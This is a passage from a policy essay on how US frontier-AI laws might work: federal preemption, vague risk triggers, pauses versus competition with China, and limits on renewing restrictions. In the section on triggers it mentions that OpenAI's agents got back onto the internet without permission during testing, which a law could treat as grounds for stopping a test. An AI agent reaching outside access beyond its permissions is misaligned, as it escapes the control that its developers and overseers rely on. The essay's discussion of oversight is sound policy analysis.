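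Developers and states also disagree about who should write the rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft would also override state laws, while creating a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. One advantage is that a state could correct a bad definition without waiting for Congress, although New York and Illinois had that chance and copied California's definition.

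### Triggers that nobody has defined

The terms "unacceptable risk" and "imminent catastrophic risk" give officials broad discretion. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the state of the science, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interest against their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the law to fix the vagueness. Its blueprint (ARI, 2026) would hold every covered developer's framework to minimum federal standards that define what counts as adequate.

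California never defined "unreasonable risk" for self-driving cars either, but the DMV has been able to apply the term because officials had crash reports, mileage and videos of cars in closed lanes. A vague trigger is much harder to apply when one measure nearly doubles while another stays low, as happened with Anthropic's higher biology threshold.

Some triggers don't require anyone to estimate a risk. A law could make a developer stop a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, and restart only after an outside evaluator has checked the repair. An outside evaluator might also have missed the flaw that let OpenAI's agents back onto the internet in July, but OpenAI would not have decided alone whether to restart. Event triggers can't cover every danger, because a model may help someone make a weapon without causing any visible event until it is too late.

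### Rivals who keep going

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Critics of his own plan can make the same argument against any delay. His reply, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as chip export controls, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that the lead is limited, but he thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the lead allows. He concludes that the United States should pause and seek an international agreement.

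The proposals would shorten the lead by very different amounts. If the AI Futures Project's model is roughly right, a 60-day wait would shorten it by two to four months, a large part of a lead measured in months. Incident reports and evaluators inside the company would shorten it very little. An audit before every release could shorten it by anywhere from days to a year, depending on how many qualified auditors exist.

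Domestic competition is easier to deal with. OpenAI and Anthropic made exceptions to their commitments because rivals might not keep theirs, and a law that bound all American developers would remove much of that excuse. Companies that only agree to slow down voluntarily can still use it. Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and that its leaders now call for shared limits on superintelligence, but they don't specify a role for government or a way to enforce the limits.

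### Temporary stages that become permanent

A restriction meant to last a few weeks can also become routine. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about "creeping proceduralism" applies here, and Amodei would let an agency extend his waiting period substantially. The FRONTIER Act has the best answer among these proposals. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final one after 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, but a developer can challenge each one in court.

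Permission can also become permanent, as it nearly has for the muscular dystrophy drug Exondys 51. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer keep a model on sale unless the government acts. This follows the American approach to medicines rather than the EU's, which requires yearly renewals.

The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint. A federal agency would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The evaluation's influence would therefore depend on whether the agency had enough staff to finish in time. Such a deadline protects developers from slow officials, and releasing a model before the evaluation ends may be a tolerable risk if the developer can still switch it off or restrict it. But developers of open-weight models should have to wait for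 the results even if the agency misses its deadline, because the agency can't reverse the release if it later finds a problem.
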